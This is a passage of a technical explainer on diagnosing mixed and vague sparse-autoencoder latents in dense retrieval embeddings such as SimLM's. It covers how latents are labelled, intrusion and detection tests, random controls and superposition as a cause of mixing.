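# Mixed and vague latents in dense retrieval embeddings: diagnosis, causes and effect on explanations of ranking

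## How a dense retriever ranks documents and how its embeddings are split into latents

Dense retrieval is a text search method in which a neural network turns each query and document into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the search engine ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. This method can find a document that answers a query without repeating any of its words. But people can't read the vectors, because the numbers in them have no labelled meanings. The only recorded reason for a document's high rank is its similarity score.

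Since 2024, several research groups have tried to name what a retriever's embeddings encode by using a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites each vector as a short list of active units, called latents. A language model reads the texts on which a latent is active and writes a label for it. The labels of the latents shared by a query and a document then serve as an explanation of the match. Some latents make poor explanations because they respond either to texts on unrelated topics or to something so broad, such as an explanatory tone, that sharing it explains very little.

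### From a passage to a score

Keyword search, the older method, counts the query's words in each document and gives rare words more weight. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) point out in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* that it fails when the query and the document use different words for the same thing ("cat" and "kitty") or the same word for different things (the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money).

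A dense retriever replaces the count with two encoders, one for queries and one for documents. Both are language models, and in many systems they are the same model. An encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. Pooling then reduces these vectors to a single one, the embedding. One common method keeps only the vector of a marker token at the start of the text, and another averages the vectors of all the tokens. The embedding of a hundred-word passage contains as many numbers as that of a three-word query, and it has to hold everything the retriever will use about the passage.

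Write $\mathbf{q}$ for the query's embedding and $\mathbf{x}$ for the document's. The score is either their dot product or their cosine:

$$s = \sum_j q_j x_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad s = \frac{\sum_j q_j x_j}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

The dot product multiplies the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so it is large when both point the same way. Cosine similarity also divides by the embeddings' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. Since the document embeddings do not depend on the query, the engine can compute and store them in advance. When a query arrives, the engine encodes only the query and looks for the nearest document embeddings.

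The encoders usually learn by contrastive training. For each query $q$ the training data hold a passage $d^+$ that answers it and a number of passages $d^-$ that do not, which might be the answers to other queries or the near misses of an earlier search. The loss for one query is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s(q,d^-)}}$$

The fraction is the right passage's share of the total. If the right passage scores 3 and two wrong ones score 2 and 1, the share is about 0.67. If training raises the 3 to a 4, the share rises to 0.84 and the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.17. Some retrievers go through another stage first. In *SimLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) pre-trained their network on unlabelled text to compress each passage into one vector before fine-tuning it for search. Latents from their retriever, also called SimLM, appear most often below.

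The contrastive loss does not tie individual coordinates to meanings. Applying the same rotation to all query and document embeddings changes their coordinates but leaves every dot product and cosine the same. Park and colleagues give this as a reason not to read the dimensions one at a time, and they checked it on SimLM. They took the nine passages that activated a dimension most strongly, added a tenth that did not activate it, and had the language model GPT-4.1 mini pick the odd one out. It succeeded 46% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, so the dimensions are not noise, but the model succeeded 86% of the time with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

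### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an embedding apart and puts it back together. From an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ dimensions the encoder computes $m$ activations, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

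The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each latent. The dot product of that row with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the embedding points in the direction to which the latent responds, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result by a constant. The function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all of the $m$ results to zero. A result that survives is the activation $z_i$ of latent $i$. On the other side, $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each latent, its decoder direction, so the second equation amounts to

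$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} z_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

The decoder starts from a fixed vector, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the direction of each active latent, scaled by that latent's activation. The latents and their decoder directions form the dictionary.

Training lowers the reconstruction loss $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the embedding and its rebuilt version, over a large collection of texts. This loss uses no topic labels or judgements about which document answers which query, so a latent acquires a meaning only to the extent that a meaningful direction is an efficient way to rebuild many embeddings. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) considered this loss insufficient for search. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, they added a second term that penalises reconstructions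 that change the relative scores of a query's documents.

The limit on active latents matters as much as the loss. Because there are far more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild any one embedding, and without a limit the network could spread each embedding over thousands of latents. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest activations for each text and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK, the rule that Park and colleagues chose, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ texts, so a passage with a lot of content may have forty active latents while one with little content has twenty. After training there is no batch to compare with, so a fixed threshold determines which latents are active. Park and colleagues set this threshold to the average of the $k$-th largest activation over their data and count a latent as active only above that value.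 In their dictionary, $k$ is therefore a target for the average number of active latents per text, and the number varies between texts.

The running example will be Park and colleagues' SimLM dictionary. SimLM's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and the dictionary has 32 times as many latents, or 24,576. Park and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 million passages and 0.5 million queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of web passages and search queries. They trained versions with $k$ at 32, 48, 64 and 128. At $k = 32$, a text activates 32 of the 24,576 latents, or roughly one in 770. Each training batch of 4,096 texts therefore produced 131,072 activations, a little over five per latent if they spread evenly.

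Activations do not spread evenly across latents, and a latent that is never among the $k$ kept never improves. An auxiliary loss term therefore uses "dead" latents, those inactive for 20 training steps, to help reconstruct the embedding. This may not revive all of them. When Park and colleagues later built a search index from the $k = 32$ version, keeping at most 24 latents per passage, they reported a vocabulary of 11,709 latents, less than half the dictionary. Training also rescales each decoder direction to length 1 at every step, so an activation of 3 contributes a vector of the same length whichever latent it belongs to.

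The rebuilt embedding is never exact. Park and colleagues divide its squared error by that of always guessing the average embedding, and this ratio is 19% at $k = 32$ and 11% at $k = 128$. An explanation in terms of latents covers only the rebuilt part. The SimLM dictionary labels quoted below come from the $k = 32$ version. GPT-4.1 mini wrote them from the passages that activated each latent most strongly.

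### One label, several possible latents

A latent might fire on passages about high blood pressure, coastal rainfall and the cast of a television series, and carry the label "health, climate and entertainment". Real labels can look just as odd. For the embedding model MiniCPM, Kang and colleagues list one latent labelled "movie, technology, vehicle, animal, mechanics" and another labelled "blood, language, difference, country, education". A language model wrote these keyword lists from patterns of tokens. Such a list can make a coherent latent look mixed, so the label alone does not show what kind of latent it describes.

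The latent could be mixed, which researchers also call polysemantic. Its passages are about blood pressure, rainfall and actors, and have no topic in common. One possible reason is superposition, in which the retriever stores more features than its embedding has dimensions. When a query and a document that are both about blood pressure activate the latent, its label also lists rainfall and actors, which are irrelevant to the match.

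Or all the passages might be short factual summaries for a general reader. In that case the topics are incidental, and a different handful of passages would have produced "law, cooking and travel". Such a latent is vague because it responds to a real property of the text, but one that a very large number of texts share. In the SimLM dictionary, for example, a passage that lists prices and incomes of the 1960s activates latent 8033, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", at 4.94, but latent 8983, "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", at only 0.90.

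Park and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each activation by the logarithm of the latent's rarity, which reduces latent 8033 to 0.00. If the logarithm is natural, their figures imply that latent 8983 fires on about one passage in 600 and latent 3486, "Fact-based encyclopedic descriptive prose", on about one in six. Latent 8033, the strongest on the 1960s passage before the weighting, fires on practically all passages, so it cannot be used to distinguish this one from the others.

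Vague latents also appear alongside useful ones in the same explanation. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists the latents shared by a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage on surplus value. A plain sparse autoencoder yields two, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". The first narrows the topic to economics, but the second could describe most textbooks, whatever their subject.

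The remaining possibility is that the latent is sound but its label is bad. For example, every passage that activates a latent might be about heatwaves at open-air concerts, including the heatstroke cases, the forecast and the cancelled headline act. This is one fairly specific subject, but a label-writer who sorts the vocabulary into familiar headings will still come up with health, climate and entertainment. Rewriting the label is enough to fix this problem. It doesn't help with a mixed latent, because no better description exists, or with a vague latent, because even an accurate label is a poor explanation.

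Whether a latent is mixed or vague is a matter of judgement, because any set of texts has something in common if the description is loose enough. For example, latent 10630 in the SimLM dictionary is described as "Multifaceted protective actions across legal, psychological, and social domains". Some readers will see this as one broad idea of protection, and others as three subjects that happen to use similar words. The fairest test seems to be whether the proposed common thread would let a person predict the next passage on which the latent fires. "Protection" might pass this test, but "informative text" would fail because it is too broad.

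### Latents that follow a word

The label "health, climate and entertainment" can also arise when passages share a word but no subject, as with passages about the flu season, the rainy season and the second season of a television series. "Season" is ambiguous in the same way as "bank". This ambiguity comes from English and would exist without any neural network, so it isn't evidence that the dictionary has merged separate features. It is also easy to label, because "uses of the word 'season'" describes the passages exactly.

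The SimLM dictionary has many latents of this sort. The published latent closest to the invented example is labelled "Ambiguous term referencing band, contracts, and medical contexts". The term is probably "cure", which would explain why the label mixes music, law and medicine. The Cure are a rock band, a party to a contract can cure a breach, and Park and colleagues show the latent firing on a string of searches such as how to cure sunburn. Other labels make the shared word clearer, such as "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards".

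A latent that responds to a word in any of its senses can help explain a ranking if other latents accompany it. For the query "when does the fall start", keyword search gives a high score to a physics passage about how fast things fall to earth. The query and the correct passage share latent 11251, "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", which would presumably fit the physics passage just as well. They also share "Solstices and equinoxes define seasonal cycles" and "Temperature variability in October weather", which indicate that the query means the season. Someone who saw only latent 11251 would learn that the word matched, but not in which sense.

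Some of these latents, however, seem to respond to a word together with part of what the retriever has learned to associate with it. Kang and colleagues report one labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions" on a passage about the fees of divorce lawyers. The word explains that match, since the passage mentions issues settled in and out of court. But they also list a nearly identical label, "tennis, courts, justices, championships", for the query "best wr in nfl history", which mentions neither kind of court. In the SimLM dictionary, latent 6445, "Polysemous term 'host' across diverse domains", fires on a sentence about how an organism defends itself against pathogens. The organism is a host, but the sentence does not use the word. Measuring how much the word and the association each contribute requires testing the latent on passages that use the word in an unrelated sense and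 on passages that express the idea without the word.

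## Labelling a latent and testing whether the label holds

The SimLM labels quoted so far come from a short automated procedure. Park and colleagues collected the 30 MS MARCO passages that activated each latent most strongly and asked GPT-4.1 mini to name what they had in common. Cai and colleagues used nearly the same prompt with Qwen3-32B. Both groups also tested the quality of their latents or labels, but a mixed latent can get a clean label from this procedure and still do well on the tests.

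### From thirty passages to eight words

Thirty passages are a very small sample. Latent 8983, the one about 1960s prices, seems to fire on one passage in 600, or about 14,700 of the 8.8 million passages, so the label-writer reads 0.2% of them. For latent 3486, the encyclopedic prose latent, it reads 30 out of about 1.5 million.

The sample is also one-sided because it contains only the strongest activations. Suppose a mixed latent fires at around 6 on passages about blood pressure and at around 3 on passages about rainfall and television casts. All thirty passages in the sample will then be about blood pressure. The label will be "High blood pressure", and even a careful human reader would choose the same label from those passages.

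When the label-writer does receive passages on several topics, the prompt discourages it from reporting them. The prompt introduces the texts as examples in which "a certain common pattern might be present". It requires an interpretation of one to eight words, rules out lists of interpretations, and allows the model to leave out examples it finds uninformative. If the thirty passages were ten on blood pressure, ten on rainfall and ten on television casts, the accurate label would be "blood pressure, rainfall and television casts", which is short enough but is a list. A model that follows the prompt can name one topic and treat the other twenty passages as uninformative, which makes the mixed latent look clean. It can also give a description broad enough to cover all thirty, such as "informative explanations of everyday topics", which makes the mixed latent look vague.

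This makes some published labels hard to interpret. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the query is a geometry problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle, and the document is a problem about two intersecting circles. The only latent they share under a plain sparse autoencoder is labelled "Step-by-step guides for technical tasks". That latent may respond to step-by-step writing, or it may respond to geometry, cooking and software installation, and the label is a phrase chosen to cover all three.

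Despite the ban on lists, GPT-4.1 mini's labels were sometimes lists with a few introductory words, such as "Ambiguous term referencing band, contracts, and medical contexts" and "Multifaceted protective actions across legal, psychological, and social domains". Searching a dictionary's labels for words like "ambiguous", "varied", "multifaceted" and "dual" is therefore a quick way to find latents worth checking again. The absence of such words is not evidence that a latent has a single meaning.

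### The intrusion test

A latent can be judged without its label. Park and colleagues did this with an odd-one-out test, in which GPT-4.1 mini found the intruder among ten passages 86% of the time. They adapted it from a 2009 test in which people look for the word that does not belong in a list. Cai and colleagues ran the same test on 500 latents per dictionary, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, to help choose between seven sparse autoencoder designs.

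The judge can succeed without finding anything that all nine passages share. If three passages are about blood pressure, three about rainfall and three about television casts, the judge can easily spot an intruder about sourdough bread because it is the only passage that shares its topic with no other. The latent then passes the test even though it mixes three unrelated topics.

The nine passages would not usually divide so evenly, but a judge could still find the intruder most of the time. Suppose each passage is equally likely to come from any of the three topics, and the intruder is always about something else. A judge who picks the text that shares its topic with no other, and guesses when there is more than one such text, will be right about 83% of the time. With two topics the figure is 98%. Park and colleagues' 86% is therefore compatible both with a dictionary of clean latents that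 the judge sometimes misreads and with one in which a large share of the latents are mixed.

Vague latents have the opposite problem. If the nine passages are all explanatory but each covers a different subject, the judge has very little basis for picking out the intruder, because a random MS MARCO passage is quite likely to be explanatory too. A low intrusion score is therefore decent evidence that a latent is vague or incoherent, but a high score doesn't show whether it has one meaning or several.

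Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a version of the test that is harder for mixed latents to pass. They worked with a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and showed four activating texts and one intruder, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Because four texts offer fewer partners to find, the success rate of the partner-seeking judge described above would drop from 83% to 56% on a latent with three equal topics. They also took all four texts from the same tenth of the latent's activation range and ran the test on every tenth, whereas Park and colleagues used only the top nine passages.

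Paulo and Belrose acted as judges themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time on average over 56 latents, and 78% when the texts came from the highest tenth. A third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as they did (a rank correlation of 0.85), but found most of them somewhat less clear. This supports using a language model as the judge, although the human judges knew what the experiment was for.

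In another experiment, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four texts came from the highest tenth and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. If the latent had one meaning and were simply on or off, the expected rate would be 20%, the same as guessing. Weak activations evidently often come from a different sort of text than strong ones, so a label written from the top thirty passages may describe only the top of the range.

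### The detection score

The detection score tests the label itself. It comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), and Cai and colleagues use it for their retrieval latents. A language model reads the label and a set of texts, half of which activate the latent, and decides for each text whether the label applies. The score is the share of correct answers. On a balanced set it equals

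$$\text{detection score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating texts accepted} + \text{share of non-activating texts rejected})$$

Suppose a latent fires equally on health, climate and entertainment, and is labelled "health". The judge sees 60 activating texts, 20 on each topic, and 60 non-activating texts on other subjects. It accepts only the 20 health texts, which are one third of the activating texts, and correctly rejects all 60 non-activating texts. The score is $(1/3 + 1)/2 \approx 0.67$. With the label "informative text", the judge accepts all 120 texts and the score is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.50$, the same as chance. The forbidden label "health, climate or entertainment" would score 1.

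The score does penalise mixing, but a score of 0.67 can have other causes. A latent that fires on health in general but is labelled "high blood pressure" also scores 0.67 if a third of its activating passages are about blood pressure. The score also rises quickly when one topic dominates. If 80% of the activating texts are about health, the label "health" scores 0.90 despite the other 20%. If the activating texts come only from the strongest activations, and those are all about health, the label scores 1.

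An accurate label for a vague latent can also score well. "Fact-based encyclopedic prose" may fairly reliably separate the passages that activate latent 3486 from those that don't. The latent is a poor explanation because it fires on one passage in six, and a balanced test set hides this because it always contains equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. The firing rate therefore needs to be reported with the score.

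Drawing the test texts at random instead would be worse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, at mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. A random test set will probably contain neither. A judge given the label "Socrates" would then correctly reject every text, and the test would miss that the latent also fires on Los Angeles.

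The test texts can also reveal the answer without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored results for fuzzing, a related score in which the judge sees a text with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In the activating examples, the strongest activation always fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked did better than the language models that had produced the stored scores. Retrieval latents fire on whole passages, so this exact shortcut does not arise, but similar ones could. If most activating texts are long passages and most of the others are short queries, length alone will predict the answer. An easy check is to run the test again with another latent's label, which should lower the score to about 0.50 if the score depends on the label.

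Scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices dominate the variance in autointerpretability scores. These choices include the judge, the prompt and the way texts are sampled, none of which is a property of the latent.

### A procedure that can find mixing

It is better to write the label from passages sampled across the latent's whole activation range, so that topics that activate it only weakly have a chance to appear. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) samples this way for its detection test, drawing 50 activating texts from ten equal slices of the range. Taking ten passages from each slice would give a hundred, half for writing the label and half for testing it.

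The next step is to group the passages before writing any labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a way to do this for language models. The method samples texts at several high percentiles of activation, embeds them with a sentence-embedding model, clusters the vectors and labels each cluster. For a retriever's latents, the embedding model should differ from the retriever under study. Otherwise the clusters depend on the same geometry that the test is meant to judge.

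The clustering method, $k$-means, always returns the number of clusters it is given, so it would split a coherent latent into three as readily as a mixed one. One way to test the clusters is to score each cluster's label on held-out passages from the others. For the latent that fires on heatwaves at open-air concerts, the clusters might be about heatstroke, forecasts and cancelled shows. If the label-writer describes each cluster fully, its label will mention the heat and the concert and will fit many passages in the other two, so the clusters should be merged. For a latent that mixes blood pressure with rainfall, the blood pressure label will fit none of the rainfall passages, so those clusters should stay separate.

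Paulo and Belrose's five-text format gives a second check. The judge sees four passages from one cluster and one from another, all of which activate the latent, and tries to pick the odd one out. If the latent is about one specific thing, the judge should do little better than the 20% expected from guessing. If the judge finds the odd passage nearly every time, the clusters are about different subjects. They might still have something in common, such as the word "season" or a style of writing, so the label-writer should also try to write a single label for all the clusters, and that label should get its own detection score.

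These results distinguish the cases described in the previous section. Each cluster in a mixed latent has a good label, but the only label that works for the whole latent is a list. A vague latent has a single label that holds, and it fires on a large part of the collection. A latent that follows a word has a single label that names the word. If a latent fires rarely and a specific label holds, the latent was sound and only the old label was bad.

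The choice of non-activating texts matters as much as the choice of activating ones. If the non-activating texts are random passages, the labels "health" and "high blood pressure" score equally well on a latent that fires only on blood pressure, because both exclude unrelated topics such as sourdough. Passages on cholesterol or heart rate that do not activate the latent would distinguish the labels, because only "health" covers them. If half of the non-activating texts are of this kind, the score for "health" drops to $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$, while the score for "high blood pressure" stays close to 1. One can find such passages by taking the nearest neighbours of each activating passage in the separate embedding model and keeping those on which the latent is inactive.

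All this takes several times as many language model calls as a single label does. But checking one explanation requires testing only the latents that appear in it. Park and colleagues list five for the query "when does the fall start".

### Random controls

A label that passes the test predicts which texts activate the latent, but the latent may not be something the network learned. Two groups have tested whether it is by replacing learned parts with random ones.

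In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each, some by redrawing the weights and one by restoring the model to its state before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained and random versions, sampled 100 latents from each, and had Llama 3.1 70B write labels and score them by fuzzing. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models. A further control, which replaced each token's usual vector with fresh random noise, scored near chance, so the test can give low scores.

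The random networks preserve the identity of the words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens, and found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few. A label such as "the word 'season'" is easy to write and predicts the activations of such a latent very well, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned. The same could happen with the word-following latents of a retriever, although pooling a whole passage into one vector may blur individual words more than the token-level vectors in this experiment did.

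In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. In one control, they kept each decoder direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction (a cosine of at least 0.8). In another, they fixed the encoder's directions at random, so that chance determined what each latent responds to. They sampled 200 latents from each version and had GPT-4o mini label them from up to 15 texts. A second copy of the model then judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per latent. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK version and 0.88 for the version with restricted decoder directions.

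Those two numbers are weaker evidence against the labels than they appear. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and in the 0.88 version the encoder trained freely, so its latents unsurprisingly respond to recognisable things. The version with random encoder directions is the more relevant control for a label, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7. The scores therefore reflect something that the encoder learns, but they are a poor guide to whether the decoder directions, which an explanation of a similarity score also relies on, are the right ones.

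A second experiment by the same group shows that a dictionary can rebuild its inputs fairly well with mostly wrong directions. The group built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on them with the correct number of latents and the correct $k$. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, which the SimLM dictionary uses, and two other designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, which Cai and colleagues use, recovered 43%. These percentages won't carry over to a retriever, because real embeddings have correlated features and the artificial vectors did not.

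There is less evidence for retrieval itself. Cai and colleagues include an untrained sparse autoencoder as a control on the retriever e5-large, and Xetrieval's labels have visibly higher detection scores than the control's. They plot the distributions without giving averages. The comparison is some evidence for Xetrieval's labels, though Qwen3-32B both wrote and judged them.

### Measures of monosemanticity

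Other methods measure how similar a latent's texts are to one another, without a label for the latent. The simplest measure is purity, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) defines as the share of a latent's activating samples that belong to their most common class. A latent whose samples are split evenly over three topics has a purity of 0.33. A weighted version gives strong activations more influence, and would rise to 0.50 if one topic activated the latent twice as strongly as each of the other two. Purity requires a collection in which every text already has a topic label, and it depends on how finely the topics are divided.

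The MonoSemanticity Score measures how coherent a latent is without using topic labels. It is the average similarity between all pairs of samples that activate the latent, computed with a separate embedding model and giving more weight to strong activations. If two texts on the same topic have a similarity of 0.8 and two on different topics 0.1, a latent with three equal topics scores about 0.33 and a latent with one topic scores 0.8. However, the score depends on the embedding model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine similarity between two images is 0.52 with the image model CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3, another image model. Latents therefore look more coherent when measured with CLIP, whatever they respond to.

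Their own measure, latent activation coherence, uses only the sparse autoencoder. It describes each sample by the set $B$ of latents that are active on it and compares two samples by the overlap of their sets:

$$J(B_1, B_2) = \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

The score of a latent is the average of $J$ over pairs of samples that activate it. Suppose each passage activates 32 latents. Two passages on blood pressure might share 12 of them, which gives $J = 12/52 \approx 0.23$, while a passage on blood pressure and one on rainfall might share 4, which gives $J = 4/60 \approx 0.07$. The score is meant to be higher for a latent with one meaning, because such a latent tends to activate alongside many of the same latents each time.

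Filus and Pokuciński tested their measure on images only. With DINOv3, its correlation with the MonoSemanticity Score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 set-ups, but with CLIP the correlation fell as low as 0.22. In one case of disagreement, a latent that fired on animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05 on their measure and one that fired on islands and musical instruments scored 0.12, while the MonoSemanticity Score put the two in the opposite order. Applying the measure to a retriever would take almost no extra computation, since the activations already exist. However, a good latent for a broad idea, or for a word that occurs in many settings, will score low without being mixed, because it fires in varied contexts.

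Paulo and Belrose tried a similar shortcut for text, using a small embedding model to check whether a new activating text lies closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. The results were close to chance except in the highest tenth of activations, and correlated only moderately (0.48) with human intrusion scores. They attribute this to the embedding model encoding the whole context and missing the single word on which the latent fires. That should matter less for a retriever, whose latents respond to the whole passage.

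*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses the known meanings of ambiguous words, instead of similarity, as the basis for its test. For a retriever, one could collect pairs of passages that use a word such as "fall" in the same sense or in different senses, and see which latents fire on both. Latent 11251, "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", would presumably fire on both autumn and falling objects, whereas the latent for solstices and equinoxes should fire only on autumn. This is the most direct way to check whether a latent responds to a word or to one of its meanings. It works only for latents related to an ambiguous word, so it would not help with one that mixes blood pressure with rainfall.

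Zhang and Wang argue that averaging scores over a dictionary is misleading because it gives every latent the same weight. They evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders trained on language models and weighted each latent by its dominance, meaning its share of the total activation on a text. The ten latents that fire most often made up 7.8% of the activation on a text in the median dictionary, and over 30% in some. The dominant latents were also systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In an extreme example from the SimLM dictionary, latent 8033, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", accounts for 71% of the combined activation of the five latents that Park and colleagues list for the passage on 1960s prices, before any weighting by rarity. An unweighted average over the dictionary would count it as one latent in 24,576.

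## Why one latent mixes unrelated topics

Suppose the tests confirm that a latent fires on blood pressure, coastal rainfall and television casts, and that no single label covers all three. The cause may be superposition in the retriever, which is the usual explanation, but it may also be the sparse autoencoder, which can mix topics that the retriever keeps well apart, or passages that cover several topics at once. These causes are worth distinguishing because only some of them are facts about the retriever.

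### Features that share dimensions

An embedding with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. If a retriever represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. One network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

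Three features in a plane, with directions at 120 degrees, show what the overlap costs:

$$\mathbf{a}=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{b}=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf{c}=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the three directions represent blood pressure, rainfall and television. A passage about blood pressure alone has the embedding $\mathbf{a}$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, so the reading is correct. A passage about blood pressure and rainfall has the embedding $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. Its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both topics are recovered at half strength. If a passage covers all three topics, the vectors sum to zero, and its embedding is the same as that of a passage about none of them.

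This interference matters little as long as the features rarely occur together. If each of the three occurs independently in 5% of passages, only 0.7% of passages contain two or more. If each occurs in half of all passages, the figure is 50%.

Superposition makes the first coordinate in the triangle respond to all three topics, so that dimension is mixed. A dimension can also be mixed without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating features away from the coordinate axes makes every dimension respond to several of them, even if the features remain at right angles to each other.

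A latent has its own direction, so it can align with a single feature even when features share dimensions, but other features can still interfere with it. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a latent aligned with one feature has a value of 0.31 when only a neighbour is present. A ReLU keeps positive values, so the latent will fire weakly on two other topics unless its threshold is above 0.31.

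With hundreds of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value ($1/\sqrt{768}$). One unrelated feature would barely change a latent's activation, and 31 of them at full strength would together add or subtract about 0.2. With this kind of interference, a latent's strong activations should come from one topic and its weakest from a mix of unrelated topics. Interference would not produce three distinct topics at similar strengths unless the retriever places those topics close together.

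There is also reason to doubt that the toy result carries over to a retriever's final embedding. Shi and colleagues note that, for two sparse features in one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each. A retriever's score is a plain dot product, with no ReLU to remove interference, so an overlap between unrelated topics directly affects the ranking. Contrastive training should therefore discourage overlaps that raise the rank of wrong passages. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about generalising from their toy models to real networks. Whether real embeddings hold more features than dimensions is an empirical question, and finding a mixed latent is not enough to answer it, because the sparse autoencoder can cause the mixing by itself.

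### Too few latents for the topics

In a simple example, only one latent is available for passages on blood pressure, rainfall and television, which are equally common. The topics have unit-length embeddings $\mathbf{t}_1$, $\mathbf{t}_2$ and $\mathbf{t}_3$, and the cosine between any two is $r$. If the latent's decoder direction is the unit vector $\mathbf{w}$, the best activation for a passage on topic $i$ is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{t}_i$. The latent then captures $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{t}_i)^2$ of the passage's squared length, and the rest is reconstruction error.

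One option is to point the latent at blood pressure. Its dot products with the topics are then $1$, $r$ and $r$. The other option is to point it along the average of the three. The sum $\mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{t}_2+\mathbf{t}_3$ has squared length $3+6r$, so after scaling to length 1 its dot product with each topic is $(1+2r)/\sqrt{3+6r}$. Squaring these values and averaging over the topics gives

$$\text{one topic: } \frac{1+2r^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{average of three: } \frac{1+2r}{3}$$

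For every $r$ between 0 and 1, the average direction captures more of the squared length than a single topic's direction, because $r$ is larger than $r^2$. At $r=0.6$ it captures 0.73, against 0.57 for the single topic. So training that only lowers reconstruction error will produce the mixed latent, even though the retriever has given each topic its own direction. At $r=0$, a single topic's direction and every blend of the three capture exactly a third, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favor a clean latent there either.

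Subtracting the mean embedding lowers $r$ by removing what all texts share. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this before training, and in the SimLM dictionary the fixed vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ can do the same. However, subtraction removes only part of a style that some texts share. Suppose that 60% of each passage's squared length comes from an explanatory style and 40% from its topic, so that $r=0.6$. If every text has this style, subtracting the mean lowers $r$ to about 0. If one text in six has it, as with the encyclopedic prose of latent 3486, five sixths of the style component remains, and $r$ falls only to 0.51.

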